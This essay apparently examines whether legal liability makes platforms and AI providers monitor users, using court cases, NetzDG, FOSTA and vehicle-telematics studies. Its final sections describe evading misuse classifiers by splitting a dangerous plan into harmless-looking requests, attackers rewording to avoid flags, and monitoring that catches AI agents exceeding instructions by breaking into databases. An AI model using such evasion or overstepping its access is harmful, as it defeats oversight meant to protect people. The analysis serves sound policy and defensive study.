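The Supreme Court recently considered what a company must do once it has received complaints. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement, each identifying a connection. According to the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Cox responded with warnings and then suspensions, and could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied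 that its system had ended 98% of the identified infringement. Cox couldn't use the safe harbour because a court had already found its policy inadequate. A jury awarded the record companies $1bn.

On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough to make the provider liable.

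Under this rule, a company has less reason to avoid learning about infringement, but also less reason to act on what it learns. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that companies could now sell connections to every infringer "without lifting a finger". Cox's lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would no longer do anything. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most companies to keep following the DMCA as an extra layer of protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*). If internet providers instead stop warning and suspending customers over the next few years, that would be good evidence that they had been doing so for fear of liability.

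The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies when their users generate infringing content. The ruling doesn't affect negligence claims over physical injuries.

### Europe's ban on general monitoring

European law resembles the rule in *Cubby*. A company that hosts users' content becomes liable if it fails to act once it knows the content is illegal, and governments can't impose a "general obligation to monitor", as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Both rules are now in the Digital Services Act.

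The Act also tries to protect hosts that look for illegal content voluntarily or because another law requires it. In *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, Keller (2026), a Stanford specialist in platform regulation and former Google lawyer, doubts that this protection is strong. Under the Act, a host can't lose its immunity "solely" because it makes diligent efforts to find illegal content. A claimant can still argue that the efforts weren't diligent, or that the host lost its immunity for some additional reason. European hosts therefore face a weaker version of Prodigy's problem.

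In December 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, added a duty to check what users post. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), usually called *Russmedia*, concerned a Romanian classified-ads site. In 2018, an unidentified person posted an ad there with a woman's photographs and telephone number, falsely stating that she was offering sexual services. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court first awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court ruled for the site because it had merely hosted the ad.

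The Court of Justice held that the site was responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publishing, the site must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life. It must then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent, and refuse the advertisement if neither is true and no other exception applies. It must also try to stop other websites from copying such advertisements. The site can't rely on the hosting immunity to avoid these duties.

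According to EU Law Analysis (2025), the Court maintained that these duties don't amount to general monitoring. Keller objects, more convincingly, that a site can find the few harmful advertisements only by examining many more. The site may then learn of other illegal content, such as fraud, and could lose its immunity for that content.

The law firm Reed Smith thinks the ruling could shift platforms' attention from handling complaints to preventing harm before publication. Keller predicts that platforms will filter as much as they can afford, ban more kinds of lawful content in their terms of service, and settle cases to avoid becoming the next test. These are forecasts, but older laws have already produced some evidence of how firms react.

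### More removal

Google's search engine received 108 million copyright takedown requests in six months of 2013. Karaganis and Urban (2015) examined a representative sample of 1,800 in *The rise of the robo notice*. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that about 28% were questionable and that Google was acting on 97.5% of requests. If Google acted on the same share during the sample period, it rejected at most 2.5% of all requests, so it granted at least nine in ten of the questionable ones.

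Google's incentives help explain why it might grant invalid copyright takedown requests. If it rejects a valid request, it may lose its safe harbour and face damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, whereas granting an invalid one removes only one search result among billions. Banks face a similar imbalance when they decide whether to report a customer.

A questionable request isn't necessarily wrong, however, and the study had no comparison group of search engines not subject to the DMCA. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample was mostly notices sent to Google, so the 28% figure doesn't describe takedown requests in general. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) cautions that many studies of this subject come from people with a particular interest in protecting free expression.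 It would like more data from groups harmed by illegal content, including data on how often platforms ignore valid complaints.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allows a better comparison because lawmakers introduced it in one country on a known date. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million German users had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and usually had seven days for harder cases. The law did not require networks to search for unlawful posts, but systematic failure to comply with it could lead to a fine of up to €50m.

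Heldt compared the reports that the three largest platforms had to publish:

| Platform | Complaints, January to June 2018 | Complaints, July to December 2018 | Staff for these complaints | Where users found the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 | 500 | About 65 | On a separate page, linked from the company's legal information |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 250,957 | About 100 | In the normal reporting tool |
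| Twitter | 264,818 | 256,462 | More than 50 | In the normal reporting tool |

Facebook had the most users and by far the fewest complaints. Its complaint form warned users that a false statement might be punishable. Heldt doesn't claim to know why Facebook designed the form this way, but the design reduced the number of complaints that started the legal deadline. A firm that must act only on notice can comply by making itself harder to notify, much as a firm under knowledge-based liability can protect itself by not looking. The tactic has limits, since German authorities fined Facebook €2m in July 2019 for under-reporting complaints.

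The platforms acted on only a minority of the items users reported under the law. In the first half of 2018, Facebook acted on 21% and YouTube on 27%, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Facebook's rate rose to 35% in the second half, which the company attributed to better complaints, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Heldt found little sign of the feared wave of excessive deletion.

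These figures could understate the law's effect, because all three platforms first checked a reported post against their own rules and removed it worldwide if it broke them. *Transparency reports*, by the campaign group HateAid, describes a test with another group, Reset, in which Facebook's removal rate for illegal content was a third higher when they reported it under NetzDG than under Facebook's own rules. The test came from a campaign for stricter moderation, but it has the advantage of comparing two reporting channels on the same platform.

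Other evidence of excessive deletion is harder to interpret. The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube were legal. Platforms and the people who run individual pages also delete legal comments because they are rude or off topic, so these figures don't show how many deletions resulted from the threat of fines.

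### Did NetzDG reduce harm?

Jiménez Durán and colleagues studied the posts themselves rather than the complaint figures. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee, and used Google's software to score how offensive readers would find each one. They then compared users they expected the law to affect strongly with all other users, before and after it took effect.

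For the quarter of users who had previously posted the most toxic tweets, toxicity fell by about 19% relative to the average. Part of this fall may be regression to the mean, since people selected for unusually hateful tweets will probably post milder ones later, with or without the law. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, whom the researchers didn't select for their past tweets, toxicity fell by 5%. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko, which compared Germany with Austria, also found that AfD followers' tweets became less toxic. Because the researchers could see only tweets that were still online, they can't fully separate the effect of Twitter removing posts from the effect of users deciding not to write them.

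The law doesn't seem to have driven users away. The researchers compared the regulated platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube) with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and in other rich countries. They estimate that the law increased the number of people using the regulated platforms by 8.1%.

The evidence on offline effects comes from records of 10,080 attacks and other incidents against refugees, three-quarters of them from police data. After the law took effect, incidents fell more in municipalities where the AfD had more Facebook followers per head, with one standard deviation more followers associated with a further fall of 1%. The effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes toward refugees. The law may therefore have made attacks harder to organise without reducing hostility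 toward refugees.

The researchers also compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of 21 other countries that had tracked Germany's hate-crime record before the law. After the law, Germany had roughly 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than this average. The estimate depends on nothing else having changed in Germany at the same time, which is a strong assumption for the years after the refugee crisis.

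Together, the tweet and hate-crime studies are decent evidence that the threat of fines changed what platforms removed, and that this had some benefit offline. They don't show that platforms searched harder for illegal content, which NetzDG never required them to do.

### More screening

There is less evidence that liability makes platforms search for wrongdoing on their own initiative. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) found that a few services had replaced notice and takedown with techniques such as automated filtering, although the DMCA doesn't require them.

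The best-known filter is YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works. YouTube launched it in October 2007, seven months after the media company Viacom sued for $1bn. The timing suggests that liability mattered. But the filter also lets copyright owners collect advertising revenue from other people's uploads, so YouTube could keep popular videos online and share the income. A filter with no commercial benefit would be better evidence of whether liability leads firms to monitor.

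A firm that builds a monitoring system because of one kind of liability can cheaply extend it to other kinds of content, as YouTube could with its filter. Heldt reports that the company told German authorities it already filtered every uploaded video for unlawful content, and that it counted this filtering toward its compliance with NetzDG.

### Leaving the market

The third response is to stop offering the service. In 2018, Congress cut back Section 230 with FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. The law made platforms liable if they knowingly promote or facilitate trafficking, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021). It also made it a crime to run a platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

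The classified-ads site Craigslist closed its American personals section in March 2018, within days of Congress passing the bill. It said it couldn't take the legal risk without endangering its other services. The section had many ordinary dating ads, but they were free, so Craigslist lost little revenue by closing it. Hiring enough people to tell dating ads from disguised prostitution ads would have cost far more.

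FOSTA's effect on the wider market is less certain. On 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed it, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that many operators then moved their platforms overseas, while buyers and sellers scattered across other sites. This made it harder for the police to collect tips and evidence. According to FEDagent's *GAO Releases Report on Online Sex Trafficking and Enforcement Actions*, the auditors couldn't separate FOSTA's effect from that of the Backpage seizure. Craigslist made its decision before the seizure, so the seizure can't explain it.

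Prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal provision only once by the end of 2020. The auditors identified one civil claim under it, which failed. A firm may therefore leave a market over a liability that courts almost never impose, if the penalty is severe and the business brings in little money.

### How far this applies to AI

Outsiders detected most of the misuse in these examples. Record companies' contractors found Cox's infringing customers, and Twitter's users reported hateful tweets. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so usually nobody outside it can complain. The poisoned spouse, for example, couldn't have notified the provider about questions the spouse had never seen. A relative or the police may occasionally alert a provider, but otherwise it learns of misuse only by monitoring. Liability that depends on notice would therefore give an AI provider less reason to act than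 it gives a social network, and more reason not to monitor.

A chatbot's answers also come from the provider's own model, which weakens the argument that the provider merely carries other people's words. Courts have only begun to apply Section 230 to generative AI. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two cases against Meta over fraudulent Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the court refused to apply Section 230 because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write the ads. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the court granted immunity because the plaintiffs had objected to how Facebook's algorithms spread the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because federal securities law blocked their claims.

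The law firm Crowell & Moring points to another ruling, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a platform kept its immunity although it used generative AI to moderate content. These rulings are compatible if the question is whether the AI wrote the harmful material or only helped decide what to remove. By that test, chatbot providers would usually lack immunity. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, takes the same view, according to Reason. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, did not raise Section 230 in a case Fortune (2025) discussed. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the plaintiffs in the Florida State University case argue that ChatGPT actively communicates with its users, unlike a passive store of other people's information.

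If courts accept this, AI providers will face more liability than platforms have faced since 1996. But unlike a social network, a provider can respond by training its model to refuse.

Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox* suggests that liability may give AI providers that sell access through an API a reason not to identify individual users. She would have ruled for Cox because the notices identified a connection and not the person using it. Some of those connections belonged to smaller internet companies with thousands of customers. An AI provider that can't tell an app company's subscribers apart is in much the same position. If the provider asked the app company to attach an identifier to each request, it could catch misuse more precisely, but a claimant could then more easily show that the provider knew who the wrongdoer was. Only one other justice joined the opinion, and it concerned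 copyright, so courts may not apply the same reasoning to injuries.

The other two responses would also look different for AI providers. A provider that removes too much refuses harmless requests or closes innocent users' accounts, and only the affected user sees the mistake. It could leave a market by withdrawing a companion chatbot or no longer selling to small app companies. Some of the users it turns away may move to services that nobody monitors, much as sites moved overseas after FOSTA.

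### Separating liability from other motives

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, and it makes the Craigslist case persuasive. Researchers will be able to look for another change in behavior around 9 December 2026, when the EU's new product liability rules start to apply. But providers have known about that date for two years, and those that expected more liability may have acted early. A crisis is less useful than a planned change in the law because it brings several pressures at once. For example, OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals after Tumbler Ridge, when it faced both angry ministers and likely lawsuits.

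Internal documents can show what decision-makers discussed. In *Cox*, the record companies cited statements by employees that they would rather protect subscription revenue than act on the notices. Public explanations, such as Anthropic's for its data retention rule, are weaker evidence, since a company has little reason to announce that it fears being sued. Legal privilege usually protects advice from a company's lawyers, so the documents most likely to reveal a liability motive are among the hardest to obtain. Budget requests and emails about where to set a classifier's threshold might be easier to get.

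Researchers can also compare countries, as the NetzDG studies did. If a provider monitored the same model more closely in countries with stricter liability, safety policy alone would not explain the difference well. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence that liability has no effect. Social networks preferred to enforce one set of rules worldwide, and an AI provider that did the same might tighten its monitoring everywhere because of one country's law.

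What a provider chooses to monitor may be better evidence of its motives. A provider that mainly fears damages would probably concentrate on harms that victims can trace to it and that courts punish heavily, such as copyright infringement. One that mainly wants to prevent harm would probably also look for serious misuse that nobody could trace to it. A provider worried about damages would also probably watch a small app company more closely than a bank that could reimburse it, even if both posed the same danger.

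Researchers were able to study NetzDG because tweets were public, and takedowns because Google shared the requests it received with a public archive. AI providers' logs are private, so outsiders would need the providers' cooperation, a court order, or tests using their own accounts to make any of these comparisons.

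## Whether monitoring prevents harm: evidence from vehicles and insurance

Even if liability makes a firm monitor its customers, the monitoring may not prevent much harm. Online platforms provide little evidence on this, because researchers can rarely trace an injury to a particular post. Car accidents are much easier to count, and insurers have tracked enough drivers to test whether people have fewer accidents when they are monitored.

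### From sensor to premium

Telematics is the collection and transmission of data on how people drive. Insurers use it to sell usage-based insurance, which they price on each customer's measured behaviour. Jin and Vasserman explain in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2019) that in ordinary car insurance, an American insurer starts with a base rate and multiplies it by factors for the driver, vehicle, location, past record and amount of cover. Two 22-year-olds who drive the same model of car, live on the same street and have clean records could therefore pay the same, even if one of them regularly speeds late at night.

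A usage-based insurer collects data through a plug-in device, a smartphone app or the car's own internet connection, and then has to work out which readings predict claims. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) found more claims among drivers who changed speed sharply, reached higher top speeds, drove at night or often braked harshly. Expected claims rose more slowly than distance, so a flat charge per mile would be unfair to people who drive a lot.

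An insurer can use these readings to learn something about a driver who has never had an accident. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) describes the readings as particularly valuable where claims are sparse, though it notes that one existing method identifies aggressive driving better than drowsy or inattentive driving.

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) describes how a large American insurer set prices for drivers who agreed to monitoring. New customers who signed up received a temporary discount, which averaged 5%, and a device that beeped whenever they braked hard. Each day the insurer calculated a driving score with a secret formula. After 75 days it updated the discount, and the driver could then return the device or continue for up to 26 weeks. The permanent discount could reach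 25% and averaged 12%, or about $13 a month, and the insurer did not charge anyone extra for driving badly.

### Safer drivers or safer driving?

Monitored drivers have fewer accidents than other drivers. Careful people may be more willing to accept a monitoring device because they expect a discount, or the device may make people drive more carefully. Only the second explanation would mean that monitoring prevents accidents.

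Jin and Vasserman separated the two effects using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The drivers' insurer monitored volunteers only during their first six months as customers. If the volunteers were simply careful people, they should have stayed equally safe after returning the device. The researchers therefore compared each volunteer's liability claims during and after monitoring, using the change among unmonitored drivers to account for other trends.

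Volunteers filed 23% fewer claims while the insurer was monitoring them than they did afterwards. On average they used the device for only 142 days of the six months, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30%. They found no similar difference between the two groups in later periods, when nobody had a device.

During the first six months, drivers who volunteered for a monitoring device filed 0.014 fewer claims per person than comparable drivers without one. Better driving under monitoring explains 0.009 of that difference, or 64%. The rest arises because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would overstate the effect of monitoring by more than half.

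The same problem would arise if an AI provider compared misuse by customers it monitors with misuse by customers who have zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR customers include banks and hospitals, which check their own staff and might have little misuse under any arrangement. Someone planning misuse might also prefer an account that stores nothing. A difference between the two groups could therefore reflect who chose each arrangement. To measure the effect of monitoring, the provider would need to observe the same customers before and after their arrangement changed.

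The 30% figure is good evidence that monitoring can prevent accidents, because it comes from insurance claims and not just from driving scores. The improvement faded once the device was removed. The figure also applies to volunteers, who may have found it easier to improve than other people would. Jin and Vasserman avoid applying it to a market in which most drivers accept monitoring.

Typically only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring programme, and 27% of those who started dropped out. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) reports that the average customer would have paid $93 to avoid monitoring, because of privacy, the effort of driving carefully, or both.

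The insurer and the drivers who volunteered gained from the programme, but rival insurers lost some of their safest customers. Net of the rivals' losses, the gain was about $13 per driver per year, about two-thirds of it from safer driving. Jin and Vasserman also modelled a rule forcing the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors. Under that rule, the insurer would offer drivers less to join, fewer would join, and both consumers and the insurer would be worse off.

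Soleymanian and colleagues studied an insurer whose customers braked hard 5.5 times a day in the first week and fewer than three times a day by the 26th, partly because bad drivers left the programme. When the researchers tracked individual drivers over time, they found that hard braking fell by 21%. Mileage didn't fall, presumably because people still had to get to work. Drivers improved more in states where insurance was expensive, which suggests that money mattered as well as the beeping. The published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), adds that drivers who received negative feedback also tended to improve more.

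This study didn't measure accidents, and it had no data from before drivers installed the device. It may understate the effect of monitoring if drivers became more careful on the first day, or overstate it if they would have improved anyway, as inexperienced drivers often do. The study is most useful alongside the claims data, because fewer hard stops could plausibly explain some of the reduction in accidents.

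### Shifting the risk

Evidence from American lorry drivers is less encouraging. The law limits their working hours because tired drivers are more likely to crash. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) cites an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large-truck crashes involve a fatigued driver. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, the government required nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. The government had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

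Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the rule's effects in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using data from four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest haulage firms had installed the devices years earlier, so the researchers used eight of those firms as a comparison group for the small firms that the rule forced to change.

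Drivers did obey the hours limits more often. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that inspectors found deliberate violations in 10.6% of their checks on independent drivers before the rule, 8% after it began, and 6% after strict enforcement started in April 2018. But independent drivers' weekly crashes were 11.6% higher in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, while large firms' crashes barely changed. After allowing for the amount of freight and the number of firms, the researchers still found no fall in crashes among small firms relative to large ones. They are less sure that crashes rose.

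The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that, under the mandate, firms with a single lorry had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Drivers probably hurried to make up for the lost hours. For example, a driver who is paid by the mile and drives 12 hours a day at 60 miles an hour covers 720 miles. If a device holds the driver to the legal limit of 11 hours, the driver is less tired but must average more than 65 miles an hour to cover the same distance. Scott and colleagues use the term "offence displacement" for replacing an offence that the device records with one that it doesn't.

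The effect of monitoring depends on what the device measures. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, a critic of the study reports that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry after strict enforcement began. He attributes the fall to firms buying telematics systems that recorded speed as well as working hours, which let managers see who was speeding. He doesn't dispute the study's crash findings. Both accounts could be right, since a large firm has a manager who can act on the data, while someone who owns and drives a single lorry does not.

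The study covers less than nine months after the rule took effect, so it can't show whether drivers later adjusted. FreightWaves' *DOT* reports that the Department of Transportation told Congress the devices had reduced hours violations, but that recent events made their full effect on safety hard to assess.

An AI provider could shift risk in the same way. If courts judged it by how well it handled flags about weapons, it might move reviewers from fraud to weapons, and fraud would increase without affecting its legal record. A fraudster might also get around a limit on how many messages each account can generate by opening ten accounts. In both cases, the provider's reported number would improve more than safety did.

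A required device can also make further monitoring cheaper. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the logging rule became the basis for much wider surveillance of lorry drivers, because it had already forced their employers to buy the equipment.

### When a fleet ignores its own warnings

Telematics can help a haulage firm in court. Video may show that the other driver caused the crash, and training records may show that the firm took safety seriously. But the same system can prove that the firm knew about a dangerous driver and did nothing.

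In *Jezek v. R.E. Garrison Trucking, Inc. et al* (2022), a federal court in Texas considered a January 2021 crash in which a lorry hit the back of a pickup truck. In the preceding months, the haulage firm's monitoring system had sent the firm five alerts about the driver, four for following other vehicles unsafely and one for a near collision. The firm gave him no coaching or extra training, but a month after the crash it assigned him safety videos for a less serious incident. The injured man cited this as evidence that the firm could have acted earlier.

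The firm asked the judge to reject the claim of gross negligence, which in Texas requires proof that the defendant actually knew of an extreme risk and didn't care. The judge refused, because a reasonable jury could find gross negligence, ordinary negligence or no negligence. The two sides also disagreed about why there were no alerts from the driver's first nine months. The firm's opponent could suggest that the firm had deleted them, so the lack of alerts didn't necessarily help the firm.

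In *Telematics, AI, and the new driver-data frontier*, Haling (2026) explains why lawyers for injured people want driver data even when a firm accepts responsibility for its driver. In California, accepting responsibility usually lets the firm keep evidence about its own hiring and supervision from the jury, unless the claimant has a viable claim for punitive damages. That claim requires showing fault by someone senior enough to set company policy. Haling, who represents injured people, argues that a policy of dismissing serious alerts could meet this requirement. He also cites a California ruling that a properly enforced safety programme counts against a finding of malice.

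Firms could try to avoid the problem by collecting less data. Doug Marcello, a trucking lawyer, calls that a mistake in Trucknews' *Ignoring telematics data could expose fleets to nuclear verdicts*, because claimants' lawyers already know what data fleets have. He cites a four-lorry flooring company that lost a $26m verdict, and says the jury was reacting to its failure to use its own speed monitors. But the company might have done better with no monitors, so the case also supports collecting less data. Marcello was speaking at a conference held by Motive, which sells telematics, to an audience with reasons to like his advice.

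Having no warnings can protect a firm. Law360's *Trucking Co. Escapes Punitive Damages In Ga. Crash Suit* reports that a federal judge in Georgia ruled out punitive damages against a trucking company because it had no reason for suspicion.

Marcello's advice is still better for haulage firms than for AI providers. A haulage firm is generally liable for its drivers' negligence, so ignorance mainly protects it from punitive damages, and it has to keep electronic records of their hours. An AI provider generally has no such liability for its customers and no such duty to keep records, so ignorance could save it from paying anything. Arlen's problem is therefore more serious for AI than for haulage.

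### How General Motors' data reached insurers

Drivers in the insurance programmes knew about the device and received something for using it. Many General Motors (GM) customers apparently did not know that their cars were supplying data to insurers. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused GM and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting location and driver behaviour data from millions of vehicles and selling it without proper notice or consent.

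OnStar provides services such as emergency assistance through a car's internet connection. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process to enrol customers in OnStar and in a feature called Smart Driver, which scored their driving. GM then sold the data to third parties, including consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people and sell those files to other companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finalizes GM OnStar order over geolocation data practices* notes that insurers used these agencies. A driver could therefore face a higher premium because of a habit they didn't know anyone was recording.

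The FTC finalised a settlement in January 2026. It has two sets of terms:

| Duration | What GM must do |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Not disclose drivers' locations or driving behaviour to consumer reporting agencies |
| 20 years | Get customers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services |
| 20 years | Let American customers request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it |
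| 20 years | Let customers switch off precise location tracking where the car's technology allows, and opt out of the collection of location and driving data, with limited exceptions |

The FTC justified the five-year ban by citing GM's "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust". The order doesn't stop GM from collecting driving data, or from sharing it with consent after the ban ends.

Secret monitoring has little safety benefit. It may help insurers predict who will crash, but drivers who don't know they are being monitored have no reason to drive more carefully. Most of the benefit in Jin and Vasserman's study came from drivers who knew about the device and changed how they drove.

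Insurers might want AI providers' data even more than driving data. A life insurer, for example, would want to know who asks a chatbot about chest pains. Nothing in the GM case suggests that fear of liability led the company to collect the data, but a provider that stores conversations for that reason could also sell them. Regulators therefore need to be able to enforce an AI provider's promise to use stored conversations only for safety.

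### Insurance for AI

Insurance weakens an AI provider's reason to monitor unless the insurer charges a lower premium to providers that monitor well. In the earlier example, monitoring costs a provider $8m a year and prevents $20m of harm. If the provider has full insurance and the insurer can't tell whether it monitors, the premium is the same either way, so the provider saves $8m by not monitoring. If the insurer can check, it could reduce the premium by up to $20m for monitoring, which would be enough to cover the provider's cost.

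Some insurers have avoided the risk. Verisk, one of the data companies that received GM's driving data, also writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026, it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, the basic cover that most businesses buy. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. If the company that runs the household-advice app had a policy with that exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for the poisoning. A narrower exclusion applies to defamation and similar harms but leaves physical injuries covered.

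The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any use, development or deployment of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

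Other insurers sell cover for AI, mostly for malfunctions. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered insurance that pays if a model performs worse than its seller promised. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back policies from a start-up called Armilla, which assesses a model before insuring it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy might pay for the resulting losses.

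For this kind of cover, an insurer has to know how accurate the model was at the start and how accurate it is now. It can learn both from a set of test questions or a sample of outputs, without knowing who the end users are or searching their conversations for crimes. Such a policy gives a company a reason to monitor for malfunction but not necessarily for misuse.

Insurers can also make cover depend on precautions without a live feed of data. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy, alleging that its customer had misstated how it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An insurer of AI providers could similarly ask whether a provider reviews serious flags, then demand its logs after a claim. The provider would have a reason to do the reviews it promised, but also to worry that its logs would give the insurer grounds not to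 pay.

The largest AI providers may not find enough insurance for insurers to influence them much. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A provider that pays most of its own losses already has a reason to prevent them, but no insurer checks whether it does.

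### Where the comparison with driving fails

The clearest difference is how common the harm is. The average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data filed one liability claim every ten years. At that rate, the roughly 756,000 drivers in their main comparison would file more than 30,000 claims in six months. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million users, one user in a million was planning violence, so a group of 756,000 users would probably include no more than one such person.

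When harm is rare, it is very hard to test whether monitoring reduces it. Suppose an insurer compares two equal groups, one monitored and one not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in claims at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly 150 claims in the unmonitored group, assuming each claim is independent of the others. At the drivers' claim rate, an unmonitored group of 3,000 would produce that many in six months. If only one AI customer in 10,000 caused a serious claim each year, each group would need 1.5 million customers for a year.

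Car insurers can judge risk partly by counting hard stops instead of waiting for accidents, but only because they have data on enough accidents to confirm that hard stops predict them. An AI provider can count flags just as easily, but it has far fewer confirmed cases of serious harm to test whether flags predict harm. When harm is this rare, false alarms also greatly outnumber real ones.

Monitored drivers also behave differently from monitored attackers. Drivers want to avoid accidents because they could be hurt, so a driver who stops braking hard to get a discount has probably become safer. An attacker who stops triggering flags may just have found wording that avoids them. The provider's figures would look the same whether it had deterred the attacker or taught the attacker to hide. Some drivers are dishonest too, but they can't easily hide a crash from the person they hit.

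Car accidents are also largely independent of one another, so an insurer can spread the losses over many customers. But if someone publishes a new jailbreak, criminals could use it against thousands of victims in the same week. The provider might then release a new model, making the insurer's records of the old one less useful.

Ordinary malfunctions are much more like car accidents. A customer service chatbot may invent refund policies every day, and the customers it misleads have no wish to hide this and will complain when the company doesn't pay. An insurer could count those errors, compare companies that check their chatbots with companies that don't, and set premiums accordingly.

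## Whether misuse can be detected without staff reading customer content

A provider can refuse a dangerous request without storing it, because a classifier needs only the request. Someone who knows this can split a dangerous plan into requests that each look harmless. A burglar might ask how a type of window lock works in one conversation, when a neighbourhood is quietest in another, and how to sell second-hand jewellery in a third, and plenty of honest people ask each of these questions too.

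Suppose a provider has a million innocent accounts, and 2% of them ask each of three questions in a given month. If innocent people's reasons for asking the three questions are unrelated, the provider would flag about 59,000 of these accounts if it flagged any that asked at least one question, but only eight if it required all three.

The innocent reasons for asking these questions are often related, however. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a home security firm that routinely asks all three, the provider would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts. Examining requests together still makes detection much more precise, but someone who knows the customer may have to clear the professionals it flags.

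### What the software has to remember

To connect the three questions, software has to keep some information about the first until the third arrives. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point about every system that looks for misuse over time. The software could store the full text, or just a short label such as "asked about window locks". It also needs something to link the three conversations, such as an account number.

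Labels reveal less than text, but the provider has to choose them in advance. If investigators discover a new kind of attack, they can search last month's text for earlier examples. Labels would help only if they happened to record something that identifies the attack.

Detection also depends on how long the software keeps conversations. If the burglar waits 20 days between questions, the three questions span 40 days, and software that keeps only the last 30 days of conversations can never check all three together. Keeping conversations longer would catch attackers who spread their questions further apart, but it would also require keeping everyone else's conversations longer.

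### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), now in public beta, a customer can keep its prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. According to Pogorelec, they can also catch AI agents exceeding their instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

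When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its own storage or load it into its existing security alert software. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company can't review the conversations, and Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage.

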